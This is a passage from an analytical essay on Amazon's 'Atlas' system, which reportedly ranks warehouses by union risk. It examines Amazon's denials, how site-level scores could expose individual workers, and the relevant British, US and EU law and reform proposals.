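Still, the reply is more specific than what Amazon has said in the past. TWinFM's *Emotion Detection Analysis* covers the union-mapping software that Boguslaw traces to a 2020 memo, and quotes an Amazon statement to the BBC about respecting employees' "right to join, form or not to join a labour union". A company can respect that right and still forecast who will use it, so the older statement hardly answered the charge. Somebody with access to Atlas could check most of what Amazon told openDemocracy.

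### Whole buildings and the people in them

Amazon's strongest claim is that Atlas works at the site level. Every labour score, tier and monthly trend reported from the file is for a warehouse. Nobody who has read the file describes a score for a named worker, and those who wrote about it had good reason to mention one if they had seen it.

But this claim is about Atlas's output. Much of its input starts with an individual's action, such as answering the daily question, complaining on Reddit or signing a union card. Adding these up gives a figure for the building, but that figure can still depend heavily on a few people.

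Here is an invented example. All the numbers are made up, including the scoring rule, because nobody has published Amazon's.

In a hypothetical warehouse with 1,000 workers, staff normally post 100 comments a week on the internal feedback board, 40 of them negative. Then the heaters at the loading dock break, and 30 of the 40 people who work there at night each post an angry comment. The board now has 130 comments, 70 of them negative, so the negative share has risen from 40 percent to about 54 percent. If each extra percentage point takes five points off the labour score, the score falls by about 70, from 360 to 290, which puts the site in Tier 2 by Fong's account of the bands.

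The spreadsheet now has a new score for the warehouse, the theme "temperature" and a note that the risk has increased. It contains no names, and Amazon could truthfully call it site-level data, but only 30 of the 1,000 workers did anything different that week.

Next, the manager looks at the comments behind the change and finds that the most common keywords are "night", "dock" and "heater". A person chosen at random from the whole warehouse has a 3 percent chance of being one of the 30. On the night shift the chance is 15 percent, and at the dock at night it is 75 percent. The manager still has no names, but could probably get one by going to the dock at night and talking to a couple of people.

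That may be harmless. The manager might apologise and order new heaters, which is what Amazon says Atlas is for. But the same search would work just as well if the 30 people had been discussing a union meeting.

The file's promise of a "deep dive into the worker population driving the discussion" is therefore the phrase that fits worst with "site/building level activity only". "Worker population" could mean everyone at a site, but that would be an odd way to put it, because a manager who already knows which warehouse has the problem doesn't need a deep dive to identify it.

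How far managers can narrow the search depends on details that nobody has published. Amazon might attach a shift or department to each comment, or it might remove both. Many employers hide staff survey results for small groups so that managers can't work out who said what. With a minimum group size of 50, the manager in the example could see results for the night shift but not for the 40 people at the dock. Even then, a comment that mentions the dock would reveal where it came from. Neither the published accounts nor the spokesperson's quoted remarks mention such a minimum.

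### Opinions, affiliations and personal data

Whether Amazon's statement that it does not "track" individual opinions is true depends on what "track" means. Amazon does collect them, because each worker answers the daily question alone. If nobody at Amazon can follow one person's answers from month to month, it is fair to say the company doesn't track them. But workers log in before they answer, so Amazon could probably link the answers to names.

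The spokesperson presumably meant only that Atlas tracks no personal data. The claim would be false of Amazon as a whole, because its scanners record how fast each worker handles goods.

This narrower reading leaves out the manager training in the same file, which is about individuals. The training tells managers to seek out "informal leaders" among the staff and, Fong reports, not to focus on employees "who will never change their mind". Press adds that Amazon expects employee relations staff to find out whether workers are willing to listen to "Amazon's philosophy and the facts about unions".

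Managers cannot follow this training without forming an impression of what particular workers think about unions. Amazon may never write these impressions down. But Atlas shows Amazon which warehouses to worry about, and the training shows managers which people to talk to there, so Amazon could learn who the organisers are even if Atlas contained no names.

Amazon wrote the slides for managers in Canada, but the spokesperson was answering a British outlet. No one has shown that managers in Coventry or Sutton Coldfield received the same instructions.

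The records of organising raise a similar problem. Amazon treats the signing of union cards as a "high severity" event. Such a record needs only a date and a place, so Amazon could log it without naming anybody, but the manager who noticed the signing may well have seen who signed.

Amazon also recorded "internal activists" at LDJ5 on Staten Island and KSBD in San Bernardino. Whoever wrote that must have had particular people in mind, or heard about them from someone who did. At SWF1 in Rock Tavern, it listed the Teamsters and SWF1United, which are affiliations of a group rather than of a named worker. Amazon's denial that it tracks individuals' union membership may be literally true at all three sites, but it omits the fact that Amazon tracks organising.

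Much of Atlas consists of totals compiled from personal data, such as records of staff turnover, completed training and injuries. Adding up these records usually hides the individuals, but this works badly for rare events. If a warehouse had one serious injury in a month, everyone who worked there would know who was hurt. Comments are harder to anonymise than numbers because people mention their jobs, their managers and things that happened to them. A Reddit post also has a username, which may or may not be easy to connect to a worker.

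Amazon could mean that it removes all identifying details before anything enters Atlas, or only that the finished spreadsheet contains no names. Removing the details would give workers real protection, but leaving names out of the spreadsheet would give them much less, since managers could still read the original comments.

### Support or early warning?

Amazon's account of the purpose of Atlas is partly credible. The spreadsheets record what people were unhappy about at each site, including the shortage of scanners and batteries at Rock Tavern. A manager who wanted to help the workers there would find that list useful, whatever else Amazon did with it.

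However, Amazon's own definition of the system refers to "labour union targets" and "internal or external labour threats", which makes it hard to believe that support is the whole purpose. An external threat can hardly be an associate who needs help, and most naturally means a union. Breese also found the phrase "disruptive labour events" used for what Atlas is supposed to predict. In the passage Rosenblum quotes, the managers' "strategic responses" are for "addressing emerging risk".

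The choice of inputs is better evidence than the vocabulary, because corporate documents often refer to threats and risks. If the heaters in the invented warehouse had never broken, conditions there would be the same as last month. If 30 workers then signed union cards and a manager noticed, the workers would need no more support than before. But the labour score would still get worse if Atlas uses these events as reported. A union drive at the warehouse next door could have the same effect, even if nobody in this building had heard about it.

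The two English entries, as Novara Media reports them, mention a campaign and a strike but no grievances. Amazon might reply that workers sign cards because something is wrong, so a card is a useful sign of a problem it has missed. That is often true, but it would explain an interest in the grievance behind the card. If the aim was to find out where people needed support, one would expect the Sutton Coldfield entry to give the reason for the strike. The full rows may contain that information, but no one has published it.

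Amazon's claim that it doesn't use Atlas to monitor dissent is the weakest part of its reply. The company gives severity scores to protests and work stoppages, which are dissent in the ordinary sense of the word. Perhaps the spokesperson meant that Amazon records them to help workers. If so, Amazon does monitor dissent and disagrees with its critics about the reason.

Amazon's explanation is also open to doubt because it gave a similar one for sending its Rapid Response Team to YVR2, and the labour board found that the union campaign was part of the reason. That finding doesn't prove that Amazon's account of Atlas is wrong, but it suggests that when Amazon says it is looking into workers' concerns, those concerns may include a union. A visit from the team might also count as "support", depending on how Amazon defines the word.

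The age of the documents could explain some of the conflict. The spreadsheets use data from 2024, and Amazon may have since dropped the card-signing records or restricted the deep dives. But Amazon does not say so in the quoted reply, although that would have been an obvious way to answer the story.

### Headlines about workers and headlines about warehouses

How well the denial works also depends on which version of the story a reader has seen. *Amazon's Secret 'Atlas' AI*, de Boer's article for the technology site Gadget Review, has a headline about predicting "Whether Workers Will Join Unions", much like Novara Media's. IBTimes UK's headline is about predicting which warehouses may unionise. The table compares the main versions with Amazon's reply.

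| Account | Wording | Does Amazon's reply contradict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenblum, summary in Truthout | "tracking workers' every move" | Yes |
| Novara Media, opening sentence | "track employees and rank how likely they are to form unions" | Yes |
| de Boer, headline | "Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions" | Only if "workers" means individuals |
| Breese, headline | "AI surveillance to monitor union risk in UK warehouses" | It disputes "surveillance" but not the scoring |
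| IBTimes UK, headline | "Predict Which Warehouses May Unionise" | No |
| Fong, photo caption in Jacobin | "ranks its warehouses by risk of labor activity" | No |

The reply contradicts the versions in the first two rows, and so does the reported evidence.

The headlines about whether "workers" will join unions are harder to judge. They are roughly right if "workers" means the workforce of a warehouse, and de Boer's summary supports this reading by describing Atlas as scoring "warehouse union risk". But someone who sees only the headline could easily picture a list of employees, each with a percentage next to their name.

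The word "join" is also misleading. Atlas is about the risk of collective action at a site, including walkouts by people who belong to no union. A worker in Britain can join GMB at home on a phone without anyone at Amazon noticing, so a warehouse could have several hundred quiet union members and still have a good labour score.

Novara Media's opening is less excusable than the headlines, because the article came out three days after openDemocracy had published Amazon's denial and quotes that denial further down. The opening says that Amazon "has been accused" of ranking employees, but nobody quoted in the article makes that accusation. GMB accused Amazon of spying on workers, a broader and vaguer charge. The sentence was a week out of date when Portside reprinted the article on 23 October.

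Amazon's denial leaves most of Fong's caption undisputed. Amazon has not denied that it ranks warehouses, that it uses comments and survey answers to do so, or that union activity affects the rankings. But it disputes the caption's claim that it does this "specifically to head off union drives". "Specifically" is probably too strong, given how much of the data is about broken equipment and rude supervisors.

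The denial is a good answer to the claim that Amazon uses Atlas to give each worker a union risk score, but it hardly addresses the claim that Amazon forecasts where workers will organise and uses the forecast to decide where to send its staff. The second claim probably matters more to someone in a Tier 1 warehouse, because a visit from the Rapid Response Team affects everybody there, whether or not their name is in a file.

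### What evidence would settle it

The most useful document would be the model's specification, with its full list of inputs, the weights and the rules for moving a site between tiers. It would show whether comments enter Atlas with a login, shift or department attached, and whether managers can filter them. If Amazon removes those details and nobody can search below the level of the building, its site-level claim is right about the comments as well as the score. The claim is right only about the score if managers can filter comments by shift, for example to see those from the night shift.

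The specification would also let someone test Atlas's purpose by recalculating the 2024 scores without any inputs about unions, strikes or card signings. If the ranking of warehouses hardly changed, Atlas would mostly be measuring working conditions, as Amazon suggests, whereas a large change would mean it mostly measured organising. But an unchanged ranking would not prove that Amazon had no interest in unions, because the other inputs may have been weighted by how well they predict union drives.

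Access logs would show who uses Atlas. If the people who repair equipment and deal with safety open it every week, that supports Amazon's account. If nearly all the users are employee relations staff, it is harder to see how Atlas would get problems fixed, such as the scanners in Rock Tavern that needed batteries. Logs could also show whether anyone had searched a small group's comments shortly before a team arrived. They would not show what managers emailed each other, so they could more easily confirm a suspicion of monitoring than rule it out.

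The best evidence would be records of what Amazon did after a score changed, but the file does not contain them. Repair orders, travel bookings for the Rapid Response Team and messages between managers would fill much of that gap. Similar messages exposed the search for extra goods at YVR2.

The fairest way to read such records would be to compare pairs of warehouses with the same complaint, where only one was near a union drive. If both had broken heaters and Amazon repaired them equally fast, it would have a strong case that Atlas helps it support workers. If the warehouse near the drive got new heaters in a week while the other waited all winter, Amazon would be responding more to the union than to the cold. If Amazon sent a team of managers to the warehouse near the drive but no heaters, that would confirm most of what GMB and Unifor allege.

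Amazon holds all of this evidence. It could let an outside auditor examine the logs and the specification without publishing anyone's name, and giving a few examples would be even easier. Press has already published the complaints at several Tier 2 sites, so Amazon could start by giving the date it fixed the women's restrooms in Portland.

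## Responses from politicians and lawyers, and the law they point to

No British or American politician appears to have commented publicly on Atlas by early December 2026, and the press coverage does not seem to quote a Canadian one. The coverage also does not mention an investigation by a data protection or labour authority. The closest thing to a political response came from the European Parliament, although none of the warehouses named in the reports is in the European Union.

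British MPs were dealing with Amazon that autumn over consumer protection, not the Atlas allegations. On 27 October, eleven days after openDemocracy named the two English warehouses, *MPs press Amazon and TikTok to send witnesses to online marketplaces hearing* (Ingham, 2026) reported that Liam Byrne, who chairs a Commons committee, wanted Amazon to send someone to a hearing on the subject on 3 November.

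### The European Parliament's visit

Li Andersson, a Finnish left-wing member of the European Parliament, led seven members of its employment committee to Amazon warehouses in Germany and Poland in late October. In *Europe vs. Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk*, a post dated 28 October, the day the delegation returned, Andersson (2026) cited media reports that Amazon sorts workplaces into risk categories based partly on how likely workers are to unionise. The post doesn't name Atlas, but the description fits it and the reports were less than two months old.

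Andersson adds that Amazon's representatives "denied union risk categorization or individual worker monitoring". The first of these denials goes further than Amazon's reply to openDemocracy, which didn't deny that the company rates its warehouses. If Amazon meant that it doesn't sort any sites by union risk, the denial is very hard to reconcile with the five tiers.

The representatives may have been speaking only about Germany and Poland, or may not have known about a system that employee relations staff run elsewhere. Andersson describes the exchange in half a sentence and quotes nobody, so it would be unfair to treat it as a considered statement by the company. It would be worth asking Amazon about this in writing.

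A month later, Andersson (2026) repeated the allegation in *Wie überwacht Amazon seine Beschäftigten?*, an article written with Johannes Anttila for the German edition of Jacobin. This time the allegation was that Amazon uses AI software to predict unrest at particular sites so that it can step in early. This summarises Atlas more accurately than several of the British headlines did, because it refers to sites. The managers who showed the delegation around said that Amazon measures work processes and never individual workers, and that worries about surveillance were a misunderstanding.

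The committee's report is mostly about pace and productivity targets. The Brussels Times' *Amazon warehouse visit highlights need for EU workplace AI rules, says MEP* (2026) describes its main finding as a stark divergence between managers' and workers' accounts of working conditions. *S&Ds*, a statement from the Parliament's centre-left S&D Group, quotes the group's employment spokesperson, Estelle Ceulemans, calling for binding rules on digital monitoring. Neither the article nor Ceulemans mentions a system for forecasting union activity.

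The Parliament has some leverage over Amazon, but it works slowly. Amazon declined two invitations to hearings, and a visit planned for December 2023 never took place. The Parliament withdrew the passes of Amazon's lobbyists in 2024. According to the European Parliament's *Hearing on working conditions in Amazon warehouses* (2026), the company sent senior executives on 28 January 2026, including its chief legal officer, David Zapolsky, who appeared by video from Seattle. The lobbyists got their passes back in May. This all happened before the first article about the Canadian documents, so nobody at the hearing could have asked Zapolsky about them.

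### Michael Newman on the word "better"

Michael Newman is a partner at Leigh Day, a London law firm that often represents workers against employers. He told Breese that Amazon's description of higher scores as "better" "makes it clear that they think the union is bad". He also said the documents tell "a very different story" from Amazon's earlier assurances that it doesn't try to stop workers joining a union.

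The first remark is probably true of Amazon, but the word "better" is weak evidence for it. A labour score also improves when fewer people get hurt and the building is at a comfortable temperature, which any employer would call better. Amazon's phrase "labour union targets" supports Newman's reading more directly, and so does its statement to MPs that it prefers to deal with employees without a union in between.

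Even a clear admission that Amazon thinks unions are bad would not prove that it broke the law, because British employers may dislike unions and tell their staff so. It is illegal for them to punish people for joining a union or to bribe them to leave, but a score by itself is not a punishment or a bribe.

Newman's point would be more useful to somebody who already had a case. Suppose Amazon refuses a GMB activist at Coventry a shift change and says the rota was full. An employment tribunal would have to decide why Amazon really refused, and a document in which the company treats union activity as a risk would help the activist. It would help much less if the manager who drew up the rota had never seen it.

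Whether his second remark holds depends on which assurance he had in mind. Amazon can say that it doesn't stop anyone from joining a union and that it would rather they didn't, without contradicting itself. An assurance that Amazon is neutral would be much harder to defend now.

### British law and a score without names

British law on union activity mostly protects individuals, which suits Amazon's defence that Atlas works at the level of the building.

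That defence is weakest on data protection. The UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, puts information that reveals trade union membership in a special category, along with information about health and religion, and an employer needs an additional legal ground to use it. But the law covers only personal data, which is information about an identifiable living person. The Coventry entry records an active organising campaign but doesn't show whether any particular worker belongs to GMB, so the law probably doesn't cover the rating.

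Data protection law may cover the steps that lead to the rating. Collecting, combining and analysing personal data all count as processing. If Amazon turns comments that workers post under a login into a number for the building, the law applies until nobody can be identified. Up to then, Amazon needs a lawful reason for the processing and has to tell workers about it. In guidance issued in 2023, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, said it expects employers to explain monitoring to staff and to assess the risks before they begin anything intrusive.

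Hylton heard about Atlas from GMB, not from Amazon. That doesn't prove a breach, because Amazon may have a privacy notice that mentions workforce analysis in general terms. Whether such a notice would be enough is a real legal question that doesn't depend on whether Atlas names anybody. The regulator can also order a company to hand over information, so a complaint from one Coventry worker is a more promising way to find out about Atlas than another press release.

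The special protection for union membership would be harder to use, because a comment may not show whether its writer is a member. A comment that the loading dock is freezing doesn't, and someone who writes "We need a union in here" is expressing an opinion and may never have joined one.

Regulators have acted against Amazon's monitoring before, but those cases concerned data on individuals. In December 2023 the French regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million over its scanner records, which included an alert when somebody scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last one. UNI Global Union's *Over 20 Union Leaders Demand Europe Crackdown on Amazon's Invasive Worker Surveillance* (2024) reports that union leaders from 11 countries then asked the other European authorities to follow France's example. Their letter lists scanners, cameras and location trackers,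 but doesn't seem to have led to a Europe-wide investigation. Not all national authorities and courts agree with the CNIL. In February 2023 a court in Hanover had already allowed Amazon to keep recording the pace of workers at a German warehouse.

The blacklisting regulations of 2010 fit Atlas even less well. Britain adopted them after the data protection regulator raided the Consulting Association, which had kept secret files on more than 3,000 construction workers and let building firms check applicants against them. The regulations ban a list of people who belong to a union or have taken part in its activities if somebody compiled the list so that employers could discriminate against those people. A table of warehouses contains no details of such people. The Employment Rights Act 2025 lets ministers widen the ban, but a wider ban would cover Atlas only if a list of buildings counted as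 a list of people.

Amazon's notes about "internal activists" come closer to meeting the conditions in the British regulations, but the reported notes are about American sites, where those regulations don't apply. If Amazon had written the same thing about Coventry and kept names, the second condition would matter most, and GMB would need to show how Amazon meant to use the names.

Protection from detriment has the same limit in its wording. Under section 146 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, an employer may not subject a worker to a detriment "as an individual" if the main purpose is to deter or penalise union membership or activity. If a bad score led Amazon to send twenty managers to a warehouse to talk to everybody about the drawbacks of unions, it would be difficult for any one worker to claim a detriment as an individual, because all of them would have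 had the same conversation.

When Amazon compiled the spreadsheets, the law also had a gap in its protection for strikers. In April 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Mercer* that section 146 did not protect workers whose employer punished them for striking without dismissing them, and that this gap was incompatible with their human rights. Parliament legislated to close it in the Employment Rights Act 2025. The change matters at Sutton Coldfield, which Amazon put in Tier 1 because of a strike, only if Amazon acted against the strikers there, and nobody has reported that it did.

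### The 2020 memo and four senators

Politicians did react to SPOC, the mapping software in the 2020 leaks. In October 2020 Recode, an American technology news site, described an 11-page Amazon memo from that February, a request for hundreds of thousands of dollars to pay for the software. The forty or so data sets included the presence of local union branches and "union grant money flow patterns", alongside crime and weather. The memo listed a "Union Relationship Map" as one planned use, without explanation.

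SPOC mostly tracked activity outside the warehouse, such as who was organising nearby and who was funding it. Atlas also draws on workers' own comments, so it should be better than SPOC at finding warehouses where workers are unhappy before any union has noticed.

Recode also reported that the memo came to light after Amazon office staff noticed that an unfamiliar email address, linked to the employee relations team, had subscribed to dozens of internal mailing lists about worker issues and diversity. They looked into it and found SPOC. Staff feared that Amazon was quietly reading their conversations for signs of organising. If true, this would be closer to ordinary spying than most of what people have reported about Atlas.

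Amazon replied in 2020 that SPOC monitored every kind of external event that could affect employees' safety and wellbeing, and that it wasn't meant to target one kind of threat, such as unions, over another. In its reply about Atlas six years later, Amazon again described a broad and helpful purpose without denying that information about unions went into the system. The 2020 reply was easier to believe in one respect, because SPOC also tracked storms, which wouldn't help Amazon defeat a union.

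On 15 October 2020, Senators Brian Schatz, Elizabeth Warren, Bernie Sanders and Kirsten Gillibrand wrote to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive. *Warren Joins Schatz, Colleagues to Condemn Amazon's Anti-Union Practices* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2020) quotes their objection that Amazon classed organising as a threat equal to "hate groups and terrorism". They called the reported surveillance unethical and "potentially unlawful", and asked what Amazon does when managers learn of an organising campaign. They wanted an answer by 1 November.

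Six weeks before the letter, the Open Markets Institute, a research group that campaigns against monopolies, had published a paper on Amazon's surveillance. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the paper covered the Whole Foods system and suggested that Amazon might also move employees around to limit organising. Warren had asked Bezos about union tracking at Whole Foods in October 2018.

The senators didn't stop Amazon from forecasting union activity, since by 2024 it was keeping the Atlas spreadsheets. Schatz later co-sponsored the Stop Spying Bosses Act, which senators introduced in 2023 and Congress had not passed by July 2026. The four senators were writing about SPOC, and none of them appears to have commented on Atlas. Their main objection would still apply to Atlas almost word for word, because Amazon's definition of Atlas also uses the phrase "labour threats".

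### What American law forbids

The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector workers the right to organise and to act together over their working conditions. Section 8(a)(1) forbids employers to interfere with that right. The National Labor Relations Board has long held that employers break this rule if they spy on organising or give workers the impression that they are spying. The test is whether the conduct would tend to coerce a reasonable employee, so a union doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed.

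Amazon's point about buildings is therefore weaker in the United States than in Britain. A manager who films a picket line without a good reason can break the law even without knowing the name of anyone on it. Employers may, however, watch what workers do openly on the premises, as long as the employers do nothing out of the ordinary. A supervisor who happens to see people signing union cards in the canteen has probably done nothing wrong, and reading public posts on Reddit is probably fine too. A union would have its best argument against keyword searches of a feedback board to see where organising might start, because those are harder to call ordinary.

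Wilma Liebman, who chaired the Board under President Obama, told Recode that compiling the data in the SPOC memo was unlikely to be illegal by itself, but that legal problems could arise once employees knew the company was watching union activity. She wrote that open surveillance is coercive even without a threat, because it implies that "union adherents will suffer".

By that reasoning, Atlas became a bigger legal risk for Amazon when the press wrote about it. But workers learned about Atlas from journalists who had a union's copy of the file, while the Board's cases on the impression of surveillance usually depend on something the employer said or did in front of its workers. Amazon could argue that Unifor, rather than the company, gave workers that impression.

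Timing could also be a problem, because a charge normally has to be filed within six months of the conduct. Amazon might argue that unions knew enough to file on 1 June 2026, when The Logic described the warehouse tiers, and that their time ran out at the beginning of December. The unions' best answer is that Amazon still seems to be using Atlas, so each new round of scores could be the subject of a new charge.

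Privacy International's *Missouri workers file unfair labour practice charge against Amazon* summarises a complaint that workers at a warehouse in St Peters, near St Louis, made to the Board in 2024. They alleged that constant video and audio recording, analysed by AI, interfered with their right to unionise and made it hard to talk about injuries and working conditions. Seema Patel, who teaches at Stanford Law School, told The Guardian that such systems let an employer monitor and discipline hundreds of thousands of people in a way no group of human managers could.

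No ruling on the Missouri charge appears to have been published. A win would have helped a challenge to Atlas only indirectly, because the charge was about cameras and algorithms whose effects workers could feel every day. A picker who stopped talking to a colleague because of a camera would be a much better witness than one who didn't know about the labour score.

The Missouri workers filed their charge when the Board's general counsel was sympathetic to such complaints. Jennifer Abruzzo, who held the post under President Biden, had proposed in an October 2022 memo that the Board presume electronic monitoring unlawful if, taken as a whole, it would tend to keep a reasonable employee from organising. The employer could then try to justify the monitoring. The Board never adopted the proposal, but the memo still mattered because the general counsel decides which charges to prosecute. Abruzzo's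 successor withdrew the memo in February 2025.

The older ban on spying is still the law, and the Board has not been lenient with Amazon in every case. In April 2026 it ordered the company to bargain at JFK8. But a union that wanted to challenge a forecasting model would now have to rely on rules that the Board developed for informers, cameras and managers watching from parked cars.

### Proposals that would reach Atlas

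Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji set out a long list of reforms in *Who's Got the Power?*, the July 2026 white paper from the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the National Institute for Workers' Rights. The paper deals with the same kind of system as Atlas, but it is not a response to the Atlas debate because it came out between Sagan's article and Fong's.

Its best evidence that the problem is growing comes from surveys of union organisers, who reported electronic surveillance in 14 percent of union elections in 1999 and 32 percent in 2021. Organisers are not neutral observers, and they may also have become better at spotting surveillance. Still, the rise is large, and the figures would not include a system as well hidden as Atlas.

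The paper also cites a 2022 report that Amazon was considering a chat app for workers that would automatically block messages containing words such as "union" and "grievance". The app would have hindered organising without identifying anyone, which is a good reason not to write laws only about named individuals.

| Proposal | What it would do | Would it reach Atlas? |
|---|---|---|
| State data minimisation laws | Limit the data that employers may collect | Probably the comments and survey answers, if the law doesn't count forecasting unrest as a legitimate need |
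| State laws on automated decisions | Ban or restrict harmful systems | Only if they cover decisions about sites, such as where to send managers |
| No Robot Bosses Act | Stop employers leaving decisions about workers to software alone | Unlikely, since managers use the scores and no one has reported that Atlas hires or fires |
| Stop Spying Bosses Act | Require disclosure of monitoring and ban data collection that interferes with organising | Yes, more directly than any other bill here |
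| Board presumption against intrusive surveillance | Make the employer justify the monitoring | Probably, because coercion doesn't depend on names |
| Board disclosure rule | Make disclosure a condition of lawful surveillance | Yes, if the Board counts Atlas as surveillance |
| Wider use of the Fair Credit Reporting Act | Let workers see reports that outside firms compile on them | No, because Amazon compiles Atlas itself and it rates buildings |

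The two Board proposals closely resemble Abruzzo's withdrawn memo, so adopting them would require the Board to change its position or, more likely, a new president. Frerick and colleagues also want Congress to pass the PRO Act, a broad labour bill that would introduce penalties for employers who violate workers' rights. The bill would make illegal uses of Atlas more expensive but wouldn't settle which uses are illegal. Their proposal to let workers sue under state law might matter more in practice, because workers wouldn't have to wait for an agency to act.

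Employers can reasonably object to some of this. Frerick and colleagues list the usual justifications for monitoring, including safety, theft and staff turnover, and the safety argument has some force in the case of Atlas. A company that analyses injuries and temperatures across hundreds of buildings can find the dangerous ones sooner, and a badly drafted law could discourage it from looking. The proposal that the Board treat algorithmic management as an unfair labour practice in itself is the most open to this objection. Unless the Board defined the term narrowly, it could cover software that tells a picker which shelf to go to next.

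Employers can also argue that they need to know when a strike is coming. American law allows a company to keep operating during a strike, and a business that delivers medicines has good reason to plan for one. This defence of Atlas is stronger than the one Amazon has offered, because it explains why the score includes union activity. But it doesn't explain why managers need a "deep dive" into who is complaining, and a company could still plan for strikes if it told its workers that it forecasts them.

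For that reason, the disclosure rules seem to suit Atlas best. Amazon could keep measuring heat and injuries, but it would have to tell workers that their comments are also used to forecast organising. Workers might then game the system, as employers might object, by flooding the feedback board with complaints or posting only praise. But if people became less candid once they knew how Amazon used their answers, that would be Amazon's own fault.

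The European Union already has a law against predictions of this kind for platform workers. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into effect by 2 December 2026, bars digital labour platforms, such as food delivery apps, from processing personal data to predict whether workers will exercise rights such as joining a union or bargaining collectively. Amazon's warehouses are not platforms in that sense. The European Commission plans to propose a Quality Jobs Act on 15 December, and Andersson and Ceulemans both want European rules on algorithmic management to cover workplaces like Amazon's.

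Extending the directive's ban to every employer would be the simplest way to do that. Amazon would presumably argue, as it has in Britain, that a score for a building is not personal data, so the drafters would have to specify that the ban covers the comments used to produce a forecast as well as the forecast itself. Even then, the ban would not protect anyone at Coventry, Delta or Staten Island, because all sixteen Tier 1 warehouses are outside the European Union.
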